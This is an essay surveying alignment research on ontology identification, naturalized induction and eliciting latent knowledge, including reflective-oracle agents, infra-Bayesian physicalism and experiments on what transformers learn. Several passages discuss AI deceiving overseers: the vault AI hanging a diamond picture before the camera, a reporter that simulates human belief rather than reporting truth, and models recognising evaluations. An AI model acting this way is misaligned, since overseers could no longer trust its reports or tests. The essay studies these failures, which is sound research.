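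Kusum obtained a stronger result for prediction with reflective oracles. One possible hypothesis is that every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits follow whatever probabilities the predictor itself assigns. Ordinary Solomonoff induction is not guaranteed to include this hypothesis, because the hypothesis refers to the predictor's own forecasts, but the reflective predictor does include it. The hypothesis and the predictor agree about the other bits, so their scores can differ only on the repeated bits. The predictor's total loss on those is at most the length of the hypothesis in bits plus a constant, so the probability of the repeated bits never goes to zero.

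The same method works when a rule gives only the probabilities of certain bits, or only a range for each probability. The predictor's forecasts then approach the permitted range, even if the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum's results cover only prediction, so they do not show which actions an agent would choose.

The same gap affects joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter show that an uncomputable sequence of actions defeats it, but not that an agent pursuing reward would ever produce that sequence. In the echo environment, the best policy is to output a 1 every time. If joint AIXI did this, the record would be all 1s, and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee that it learned the pattern. But nobody has shown that it would settle on this policy, since its predictions depend on its past actions and its next action depends on its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether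 joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The infra-Bayesian physicalism of Kosoy and Appel departs much further from AIXI, starting with how it handles realizability. An *infra-Bayesian* hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single distribution. The agent values a plan at its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

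Suppose an agent knows only that a coin comes up heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. It values a ticket that pays 1 on heads at 0.4 and a ticket that pays 1 on tails at 0.3, so it prefers a certain 0.45 to either ticket. It values the two tickets together at 1, because one of them has to win.

A set of distributions can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might specify every second bit of the agent's data and allow any values for the others. If the true world satisfies this description, the hypothesis is correct, although it is far too small to simulate the world. An agent can then aim to do at least as well as the known regularity allows. This guarantee may be weak when the agent knows very little.

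In the physicalist part, each hypothesis describes the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including programs that the agent has not had time to run. Kosoy and Appel then derive which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the state of the world depends on the program's output. Suppose an agent does not know whether a long calculation ends in 0 or 1. If its hypothesis implies that a lamp will be on for 1 and off for 0, then the world runs the calculation. If the lamp would be on in either case, it is no evidence that the world runs the calculation.

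This answers Soares's difficulty with the clock. A clock would pass through the same states even if a calculation had a different result, so it does not run that calculation. The agent can use the same test to find its own program in a physical world, so the designers don't have to write a bridge hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel also define goals in terms of computations. The utility function refers to which programs run and what they output, not to atoms or fields. If the agent adopts a better theory of physics, it works out again which programs the world runs but keeps the same utility function. Kosoy and Appel's theory therefore offers an answer to both ontology identification and naturalized induction. It works best for things that one can plausibly regard as computations, such as a person's thoughts, and a diamond is not an obvious example. Designers who want the agent to care about a person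 would also have to identify the program that corresponds to that person, which could be as hard as finding diamonds in an unfamiliar world-model.

The theory also places a *monotonicity* restriction on an agent's goals, under which an additional running program can never make an outcome worse. This restriction follows from how the agent infers which programs are running. A physical hypothesis can imply that a certain program is running, but it never rules out that more programs are running too. If a goal penalized a program, the agent would assume the worst and count the penalty for every plan, so the penalty would not affect its choice.

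An infra-Bayesian physicalist cannot assign a lower value to a program that amounts to a person in terrible pain than to an empty world. It can value a happy life at 10 and a life of pain at 0, and so prefer the happy life, but it can never gain anything by preventing the life of pain. Most people would want an AI to prevent such a life, so for them this restriction is a serious defect in the theory as a basis for an aligned AI, however well the theory handles changes in physics.

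Kosoy and Appel define this derivation and prove some of its basic properties, but these results are far from showing that an agent would learn quickly in a realistic world. Matolcsi studied the theory for several months before publishing *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in 2023. He advised newcomers interested in the same questions to try their own approaches before spending months on difficult mathematics. His advice suggests that the theory's benefits were not yet obvious to someone who had studied it for months, though it does not refute any theorem.

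### Universes that include the agent

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues combined the single set of beliefs from joint AIXI with the larger class of hypotheses that reflective oracles make possible. Each of their hypotheses is a *universe*, a program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each action and each observation.

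Their basic theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the agent gives some weight to the true universe, including its own decision-making. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its actions and observations converge to the correct probabilities. This condition is harder to meet than it is for AIXI, because the true universe now depends on the agent's design. Changing the agent's initial beliefs or how far ahead it plans also changes how it will act, and therefore the universe it has to predict.

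Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the condition in two ways. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new oracle that answers questions about a single predictor, the *reflective universal inductor*. This predictor is a mixture of universes whose programs can consult the same oracle about the predictor's own forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, although the same initial weights may allow more than one.

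The new oracle is closer to Solomonoff's theory because it leaves out the probability that a program prints nothing, while a reflective oracle can divide that probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1. However, all agents that use the new oracle must start with the same beliefs. Each agent can also ask it only a limited number of questions before each action, and so can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different initial beliefs and unlimited planning.

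An agent with beliefs about whole universes can learn about other agents from its own behaviour. Suppose it shares a universe with another agent, and the two run unrelated programs of 100 bits each. Describing both programs takes 200 bits. If the other agent instead runs a copy of the first agent's program, the description might take only 110 bits, including 10 to specify that the programs are the same. A simplicity prior over universes then makes the universe with the copy $2^{90}$ times as probable as Self-AIXI would, because Self-AIXI weights its policy and its environment separately. This lowers the limit on total prediction error from 200 bits to 110.

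A lower limit doesn't always mean a smaller error, and Meulemans and colleagues give examples in which the two kinds of belief lead to identical predictions. But they show that joint beliefs predict at least as well on average across universes, using the agent's own initial weights. An agent with such beliefs can also treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of these agents converge to a form of equilibrium in which each agent responds as well as it can given its own beliefs. In such an equilibrium, agents can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts defection.

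The model covers more of naturalized induction than Self-AIXI does. Some of its universes stop producing output, so the agent can consider that its own history may end. But the theorem concerns what the agent learns as its history grows, and it does not ensure that, before the first anvil falls, the agent will expect an anvil to destroy it. The agent also has unlimited computing power, apart from the limit on its questions to the oracle.

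Meulemans and colleagues keep the fixed alternation of actions and observations, seen from one agent's point of view. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a large environment may contain copies of the agent, and the agent may then have no well-defined action and observation channels. In the model by Meulemans and colleagues, the reward is still part of what the agent observes, so an agent rewarded for seeing diamonds would have the same reason as AIXI to hang a picture of diamonds in front of its webcam.

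## Human concepts inside trained neural networks

In the models described so far, somebody writes down the agent's goal and the form of its hypotheses, but nobody does this for a neural network. Engineers choose a network and a task, then run *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. If the network learns to predict its data, whatever it computes to make those predictions is its world-model. Engineers can read the numbers it computes for each input, called *activations*, but have no list of what these numbers stand for.

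A system built on a trained neural network usually gets its goal from people's judgements about outcomes, so there is no utility function whose terms someone could redefine. Ontology identification then means working out from the network's activations what its predictions imply about things people care about. Engineers can train a second network to interpret the first, but only on questions whose answers they know.

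### The vault and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this into a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

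"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The system searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest. It may find a sequence that keeps thieves out, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

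Like Soares, Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on better sensors, which the owners would be adding to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather get information about the diamond from the predictor. They argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a network to report such information.

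The obvious method is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, which receives the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, in which variables influence each other along arrows. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* would search those points for the diamond and set the human's variable to its location. A *human simulator* would use only the actions and the predicted video to calculate what a person would conclude. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating the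 observations correctly but filling in everything else by human inference.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a picture whose edges are visible | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a picture that nobody could detect | No | Yes | No |

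The two reporters differ only in the last row, which cannot be in the training data because people would label it wrongly. They therefore have the same loss, and it is unclear which one gradient descent would find. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, while a translator that answers every question truthfully disagrees with 20 of them.

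### Better data

Christiano and colleagues test remedies in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. This case must be possible but need not be likely. They use this strict standard because a method that works on systems of human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, but not that it would fail in practice.

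One remedy is to let a person operate the vault and label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses using only human concepts would do as well as the direct translator. It would fail when the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no human knew.

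The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the new science they need to understand such facts. This might take far more computation than training the predictor, because gradient descent and scientific research may be good at finding different kinds of knowledge. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to biologists.

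As a last resort, people could adopt the best predictive model a search can find and use it to label the data. In the worst case, that model would contain nothing they recognize as a diamond or a robber, and they would face an ontological crisis themselves.

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK that remains when the predictor is a simple probabilistic model and only the correspondence with human concepts is missing. They were unsure whether this was 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty. They think a change of fundamental physics, the usual example since the diamond maximizer, is an unlikely form of the problem. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of a network's calculations match no concept a person would recognize at any level.

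### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might still favour one because of its internal structure. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the translator only has to find a few concepts in a model that already exists. A complexity penalty should then favour the translator, unless the predictor is very large.

Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters regardless of the predictor, and the translator needs one parameter for every hundred variables in the predictor's net. If the net has 100 million variables, the translator needs only 1 million parameters, so the penalty favors it. At 10 billion variables, the translator needs 100 million parameters, and the penalty favors the simulator instead. The penalty would stop working as the predictor grew, which is when people would most need an honest reporter.

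Penalizing computing time is more promising. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to redo its human reasoning for each question. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage. But human reasoning about the training cases might take little computation, in which case translation would again be slower for a large predictor.

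The builder could also penalize reporters that use results from late in the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. The breaker replies with a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains uncertain. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to think so is therefore faster than the honest one.

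The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which compares pairs of worlds with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one world, but in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward by basing its answers on any hidden detail that differs between the worlds.

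More generally, a flexible enough reporter can find an interpretation of the activations that makes every training answer true, even if that interpretation has nothing to do with diamonds. Soares's clock raised the same problem. This suggests that checking a reporter's answers will not be enough and that people will have to study how the predictor works.

### Could a guaranteed translation exist?

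One argument is meant to show that no automatic method could safely translate concepts from a limited set of easy cases. It concerns a question that has an objective yes-or-no answer in every case in a set $C$. The set $E$ contains the cases in $C$ that people can answer perfectly. A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and *helpful* if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside $E$. An automated ontology identifier is a method that always finds a conservative and helpful reporter, provided the predictor's calculations contain what such a reporter needs.

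Because every "yes" from the first reporter is correct, people can repeat the method by adding those cases to the easy set, training a new predictor and looking for a reporter that goes beyond the larger set. The combined reporters are still conservative because each of them is. If suitable predictors are always available, the process can stop only when it has covered all of $C$. A method guaranteed to gain one case at a time would therefore eventually cover a finite $C$, but with an infinite $C$ it could keep gaining cases forever and still miss some, and the argument's proponents admit that they have not proved convergence.

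They find the result suspicious because how a concept extends to unfamiliar cases depends on what people want from it. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but starves, because it cannot live on any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. A method trained on factual questions would have to learn that mirroring matters for "healthy" but not for "diamond", without any information about human values. If it instead avoided such cases, it would have to recognize them, which also seems to depend on values.

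Critics point out that $C$ changes during the argument. At first it contains only cases with objective answers, but the puzzle about values comes from cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. If $C$ includes these, there is little reason to think a conservative reporter can always be extended, so it is not surprising that this assumption leads to strange conclusions. If $C$ excludes them, no knowledge of values has appeared from nowhere.

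A reporter could also answer "ambiguous", and a planner could choose actions after which the diamond is unambiguously safe. The proponents reply that ambiguity is hard to recognize, because someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to ask whether the dog can eat. This is a reasonable concern about broad words such as "healthy". But in the standard ELK case, a thief has removed the diamond and left a convincing picture. People cannot tell from the picture that the diamond is gone, but nobody disputes that "gone" is the right label. The argument gives no reason to think a reporter could not get this right, and its proponents do not claim to have proved that it is impossible.

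### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if networks learned human concepts anyway. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the physical world allows compact summaries containing nearly everything useful for prediction at a distance. It also holds that many kinds of minds will find roughly the same summaries, and that these correspond to the concepts people use. The theorem on natural latents guarantees that a translation exists when certain conditions hold, and under the hypothesis the world often meets those conditions.

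In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. They count two networks as representing the world similarly if both represent the same inputs as close to each other.

Some evidence suggests that different networks trained to classify photographs learn similar features. Networks of several designs contain detectors for edges and curves, including networks trained on different collections of photographs. There is less evidence that networks share concepts such as "dog". Researchers have also found units that respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and these mixtures may differ between networks.

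In 2026, a critic with a background in physics raised four objections to these hypotheses. One concerns Wentworth's favourite example, a gas that can be summarized by a few quantities such as energy and volume. To define the gas's entropy, physicists divide the possible states of its molecules into cells, but classical physics does not determine the size of the cells. They also have to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and the standard derivation covers only particles that barely interact. Temperature also has a different physical basis in a gas of molecules than in radiation. The critic concludes that people partly choose such summaries rather than just finding them.

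The point about cells is weaker than it looks, because changing their size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given gas, so the differences between states don't change. Temperature could also summarize both molecules and radiation well without having the same basis in each. But the gas was supposed to be the easiest case, and it still needs assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

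The critic also argues that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales that do not merge smoothly. Treating light as rays works well for lenses, but it predicts infinite brightness along the lines where rays bunch together. The real pattern consists of fine wave fringes arranged around a structure of rays, and describing it takes ideas from both ray and wave theory. A network that learned about several scales might therefore end up with several ontologies. This is a stronger objection to a single universal ontology than to translating one concept, such as a diamond in a vault, because the diamond belongs to a scale that people already understand.

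Another objection is that data never give a neutral view of the world. Every measurement requires a physical interaction at some scale, and existing theories guide the choice of instruments. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson, and ordinary cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see.

The most practical objection is that current networks may converge because people trained them on similar data. Photographs and texts both describe the world at a human scale and reflect what people find interesting, and the networks are also biased toward simple, smooth solutions. A network trained only on protein folding or the distribution of galaxies might learn quite different concepts. A defender could answer that convergence should appear once a network learns from all these data together. A critic could reply that the combined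 data would still come from human instruments, and that nothing guarantees a single ontology.

The weaker claim may be enough for someone who wants to find the concept of a diamond in a network, because a system that learns from human data may acquire human concepts for that reason alone. But this depends on how people train networks today, and it could stop being true if systems began to learn mainly from their own experiments.

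### Networks that predict orbits

Researchers can use Newtonian mechanics to test whether learning to predict well leads a network to the expected concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the movements of planets. The network had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and trained the network to predict the next bin. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

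Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalized from a small amount of new data. If its world-model is Newtonian, it should treat two situations with the same masses, relative positions and relative velocities as equivalent. They made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for very similar ones.

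They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three did not include distance. When the program fitted the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

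Part of this failure could come from the data. The planets weigh at most 0.2 per cent as much as their suns, so an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, although the force is proportional to it. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got similar results. The formula this time was $m_1 / e^r$, which omits one of the masses and falls off exponentially with distance instead of with the square of distance.

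Simpler worlds gave mixed results. One was a corridor much like de Blanc's, where the network's only input is a series of moves (left, right or stay). Starting from the left end, "right, right, left" leads to the same place as "right". Vafa and colleagues gave each place a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different routes to the same place, and whether it distinguished routes to different places. They did the same with Othello boards, where the only input is a list of moves. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

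| Network | Corridor: same place | Corridor: different places | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The LSTM, an older design that processes its input one step at a time, learned a fairly good concept of place in the corridor. The transformer did worse, although its top prediction was always a legal move. In Othello, learning to predict moves made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves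 as the right one.

This bears on an assumption behind ELK. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must in some sense contain knowledge of the tampering if it predicts the video correctly. The Othello networks predict legal moves without continuing to represent parts of the board that don't affect those moves. A predictor could similarly represent what the camera will show but stop representing the diamond once the camera no longer depends on it. Even a perfect reporter would then have no information about the diamond to translate. The evidence is indirect, because retraining a network shows which features it readily uses, and information could be present in the activations without being easy to use.

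Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with planets. Dividing space into bins gives the network no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn a map of space from the data. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from its internal representation in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear formula. The fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. These errors distort distances, which makes it hard for the network to learn a law that depends on distance.

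They then gave networks exact coordinates instead of bins and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted simulated orbits better than networks with bins did, at every amount of data tested. The concepts a network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to all the positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. With only the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did.

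A short history suits Newton's theory because the next position depends only on the last two and the acceleration:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration at distance $r$ is $1/r^2$ and each step lasts 0.2. At a distance of 2, gravity therefore shifts the planet by $0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.01$ per step. A network given only two positions has to calculate this shift, while one given most of an orbit can predict the next position without calculating it.

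The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn a human physical concept without designers building in the law of gravity. The task was easier than Vafa and colleagues' because every sun had the same mass and there was only one planet. The concept was also fragile. Changing the length of the history was enough to make a network represent ellipses instead of forces, although both networks predicted the same kind of orbits. If a designer had attached a goal to the representation of force in one network, the other would have no obvious representation to attach it to. This is the problem of unknown representation that Yudkowsky described, and it arises here with no change in physics.

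A translation would still exist. In these simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, so anyone who can read the position from the network can calculate the force. But a designer who does this is using the human theory, not the network's. Designers don't have that option in the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues, where the network's model is better than any that people have.

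### Whether the framing helps

Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to treat all this as one problem called ontology identification. In one exchange, a sceptic asked for a concrete case where the idea had helped, preferably one without a human watching a video feed. The sceptic compared the idea to the theorem that no learning method is best for every possible world. Every successful AI has to get around that theorem somehow, the sceptic argued, but engineers rarely gain anything by thinking about it.

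A defender accepted that the comparison might be right, because training on easy questions could produce the direct translator, but thought it would be dangerous to rely on this without better evidence. People can ignore the theorem about learning methods because they have seen many systems generalize well in practice, and the defender knew of no comparable record for translating concepts.

The defender had once thought that detailed psychological models of human irrationality might allow an AI to infer what people want from what they do. Thinking about ontology identification convinced them that such a model would express people's goals in human concepts, which someone would still have to find in the AI's world-model. With a method for finding them, one could ask the AI directly what its plans would lead to and skip most of the psychology. The defender added that the same problem arises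 when researchers look for signs of deception in a network's activations or try to decide whether they have interpreted a unit correctly. The sceptic accepted the reply and agreed that ELK was probably more tractable than the psychological approach.

In a separate discussion, another critic argued that safe AI does not require ontology identification, because complex networks that work in very abstract spaces were already in safe use. The same defender agreed that ontology identification is neither necessary nor sufficient, but attributed the safety of the language models of the time to their limited abilities. The defender's best example of a benefit is a research plan abandoned because of a missing step. That benefit is real but smaller than finding a fault that ordinary tests had missed in a working system, and the defender gave no example of that.

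## The argument for making the two problems a priority

A problem can be real without needing early attention. MIRI's researchers claimed that people should work on ontology identification and naturalized induction long before anyone could build a smarter-than-human AI. Soares defends this claim briefly in his 2015 paper. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defend it at more length in MIRI's research agenda. Together, the two texts contain the following argument:

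1. A capable AI will come to model the world in terms that its designers did not foresee.
2. By default, a goal stated in the designers' terms will not keep its intended meaning in the new model.
3. A learner that assumes a fixed boundary between itself and the world will make mistakes about itself.
4. Tests will not reveal these failures in time.
5. Designers therefore need a theory of the problem that the system has to solve before they build it.
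6. Researchers can already make progress on that theory.

The case for ontology identification depends on the claims about what happens to an AI's models and goals, and the case for naturalized induction depends on the claim about the boundary between an agent and its environment. Both also depend on the claims about testing and theory. Even if all six claims are true, the two problems may not deserve priority, because other AI safety research might prevent the same failures with fewer resources. To show that these problems should come first, Soares and Fallenstein need a way to choose between research problems.

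### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares and Fallenstein divide the work of aligning an AI into three parts: designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, making the design tolerate its programmers' mistakes, and specifying a goal worth pursuing. They give reliability the most space because it raised the most questions that researchers could already work on. The four topics under reliability are realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself.

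Naturalized induction and ontology identification are both part of research on realistic world-models. Judging how well an agent would do in reality requires knowing which worlds it might be in, how probable each one is, and how well each outcome meets the goal. Naturalized induction addresses the first two questions, and ontology identification addresses the third.

Soares and Fallenstein raise ontology identification again when they discuss agents that learn their goals from labelled examples. If the labels refer to items in the agent's world-model, they may stop making sense when the ontology changes. If they refer to observations, the agent has to work out which objects in its model the labels describe. Designers therefore face the same matching problem whether they write the goal down or let the agent learn it.

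Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to choose problems for the agenda. Researchers had to be able to make progress on a problem immediately. It had to be a problem that few people were already working on, so they left out program verification, although they consider it crucial. Solving it had to help with alignment specifically, not only with making AI more capable. It also had to be a problem that people could not safely hand over to an AI. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first. But if a system had a motive to deceive its programmers, they could not safely ask it to find a way of removing that motive.

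Soares and Fallenstein think progress is possible but are less sure that anyone can solve the problems completely. They also admit that work on their topics might make it easier to build intelligent systems in general. This is a bigger worry for naturalized induction than for ontology identification. Soares writes that a good formal statement of naturalized induction would be a significant advance in the theory of general reasoning. Such an advance could also help people who want a powerful AI but do not care about aligning it. Those people have less use for ontology identification, because an agent that only optimizes its own observations might become superintelligent without it.

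Whether people can hand a problem to an AI depends largely on how easily they can check the answer. An AI might prove a theorem about embedded learners that a simple program could verify, but no proof checker can confirm that the theorem's definition of "embedded" fits a real robot. Finding a definition that fits is much of the difficulty of naturalized induction. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about probability. People who understand ideal Bayesian reasoning could ask an AI for better approximations to it, but people who had never heard of probability theory would have trouble asking the AI how it should revise its beliefs, or judging its reply.

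### Models that designers do not foresee

Soares bases this premise on the history of physics. Later theories replaced Newton's, and present theories may be replaced too. He concludes that if an AI is to surpass its programmers' scientific knowledge, a theory of how it learns should not assume that today's physics is correct.

A model could outgrow its designers' terms through a revolution in physics, but other ways are probably more common. A learner may find a shorter description of a crystal without learning any physics. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, giving a network a longer record of past positions was enough to make it represent ellipses instead of forces. Designers of trained networks do not choose the model's terms, so they can hardly foresee them. This makes the premise easier to accept than it was in 2015, although for a different reason from the one Soares gave.

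It is less clear how much surprise designers should plan for. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, a reader objected to building an AI that could consider only physical theories. The reader argued that if our universe is a simulation, the universe running it might follow rules nothing like modern physics, and such an AI could never discover this. Bensinger agreed that designers around 1900 might have made a similar mistake by treating atoms as fundamental. But he suspected that designers would in practice have to leave out some strange hypotheses, because formalizing them all would take too long. The reader wanted the AI to be open-minded about ontologies in general, but Bensinger doubted that anyone could both formalize and check this. The designers of AIXI-atomic faced the same trade-off between using hypotheses that people can read and including enough of them to cover the truth.

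### Goals that may not carry over

Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. He worries that the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases, so that an AI's goal attaches to the wrong thing. Soares and Fallenstein cite de Blanc to support giving agents an explicit mechanism for changes of ontology.

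*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a much stronger version of the premise, in which human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into the AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. The post assumes this to keep the argument short, and experiments on trained networks give little reason to believe it. Vafa and colleagues' network learned gravity poorly, but Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent forces by changing how they presented the data. Soares's weaker version is enough for the argument, since a goal that refers to almost the right thing can still lead to very bad outcomes.

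Christiano replied to Armstrong's typology that values which generalize well before an ontological crisis will very probably survive it. If he is right, ontology identification is part of a larger problem that researchers could study in existing systems without waiting for a crisis.

The strength of Christiano's claim depends on what the AI has already been through. Suppose a household robot has kept children safe in 10,000 different homes and has recognized them by the same internal features every time. Its record is good evidence that its goal survives a change of home, but much weaker evidence that the goal would survive an update that replaced those features with more efficient ones. A robot that had kept its goal through twenty such updates would support the claim much better. Developers could test whether current systems keep their goals through such updates, which is itself a reason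 to prefer Christiano's way of posing the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that a highly intelligent AI could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and still pursue something else. They draw an analogy with human evolution. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they feel no need to serve that "purpose" and do not conclude that contraceptives are wrong. The analogy counters the view that an AI's understanding alone would be enough, but it does not answer Christiano, who assumes that the AI's values have generalized as well as its knowledge.

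### Mistakes about the boundary

The anvil problem and the Heating Up game show how an agent like AIXI could misjudge its own hardware. These examples matter for research priorities only if someone is likely to build an AI on similar principles. In a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse*, Yudkowsky contrasted AIXI with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for useful rules of thumb and could revise its own. He worried that an AI in the style of Eurisko would modify itself in an ad hoc way, so that nobody could specify any lasting properties for it or add them later. He did not worry that it would be Cartesian.

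To avoid that danger, Yudkowsky wanted a cleaner design. The cleanest available came from Hutter and from Jürgen Schmidhuber, another theorist of ideal learners, but Yudkowsky thought Solomonoff induction would not work as their foundation. On this account, naturalized induction is a problem for people who have already decided to build an AI on a theory they understand. Solving it would not directly help people who build AI by trial and error, because their systems may never make the Cartesian mistake.

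Another commenter doubted that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalistic agents was fundamental. People start with an intuitive belief that mind and body are separate, and many revise it when they see enough evidence. Even those who believe in souls usually make decisions on the assumption that drugs and head injuries affect thinking. A learner that models its surroundings well might likewise come to include itself in the model, provided that it survives the experiences it learns from.

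Trained language models give some support to this view. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on how often a model shows signs of recognizing that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness. In one experimental run, this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although nobody had solved naturalized induction or written a bridge hypothesis for the model. Language models learn from text, including a great deal about computers, AI systems and how people test them, so they can learn about systems like themselves in the same way as they learn about other subjects.

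However, recognizing a test requires much less than understanding one's own hardware. A model could recognize a test because it resembles published descriptions of tests, without being able to predict how a change to its parameters would affect its later choices. A model can also state a fact about itself and then fail to use it when making a plan. The rate of 20.6 per cent in one run does not measure how often the model recognized a test without showing it.

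A version of the Heating Up game would be a better check. Researchers could give a model a task in which long calculations use up a resource it needs later, and see whether it takes into account how much its own thinking uses. If models did this reliably in unfamiliar settings, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a learner needs a special theory to avoid such mistakes. Yudkowsky's worry about self-modification would remain, since it does not depend on the boundary.

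### What tests can miss

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a system's good behaviour in tests is not enough to justify trusting it. They return to the evolved circuit that turned its own board into a radio. The search would never have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features its designers thought relevant. A test environment has the same weakness because it contains only the opportunities for misbehaviour that its designers thought of.

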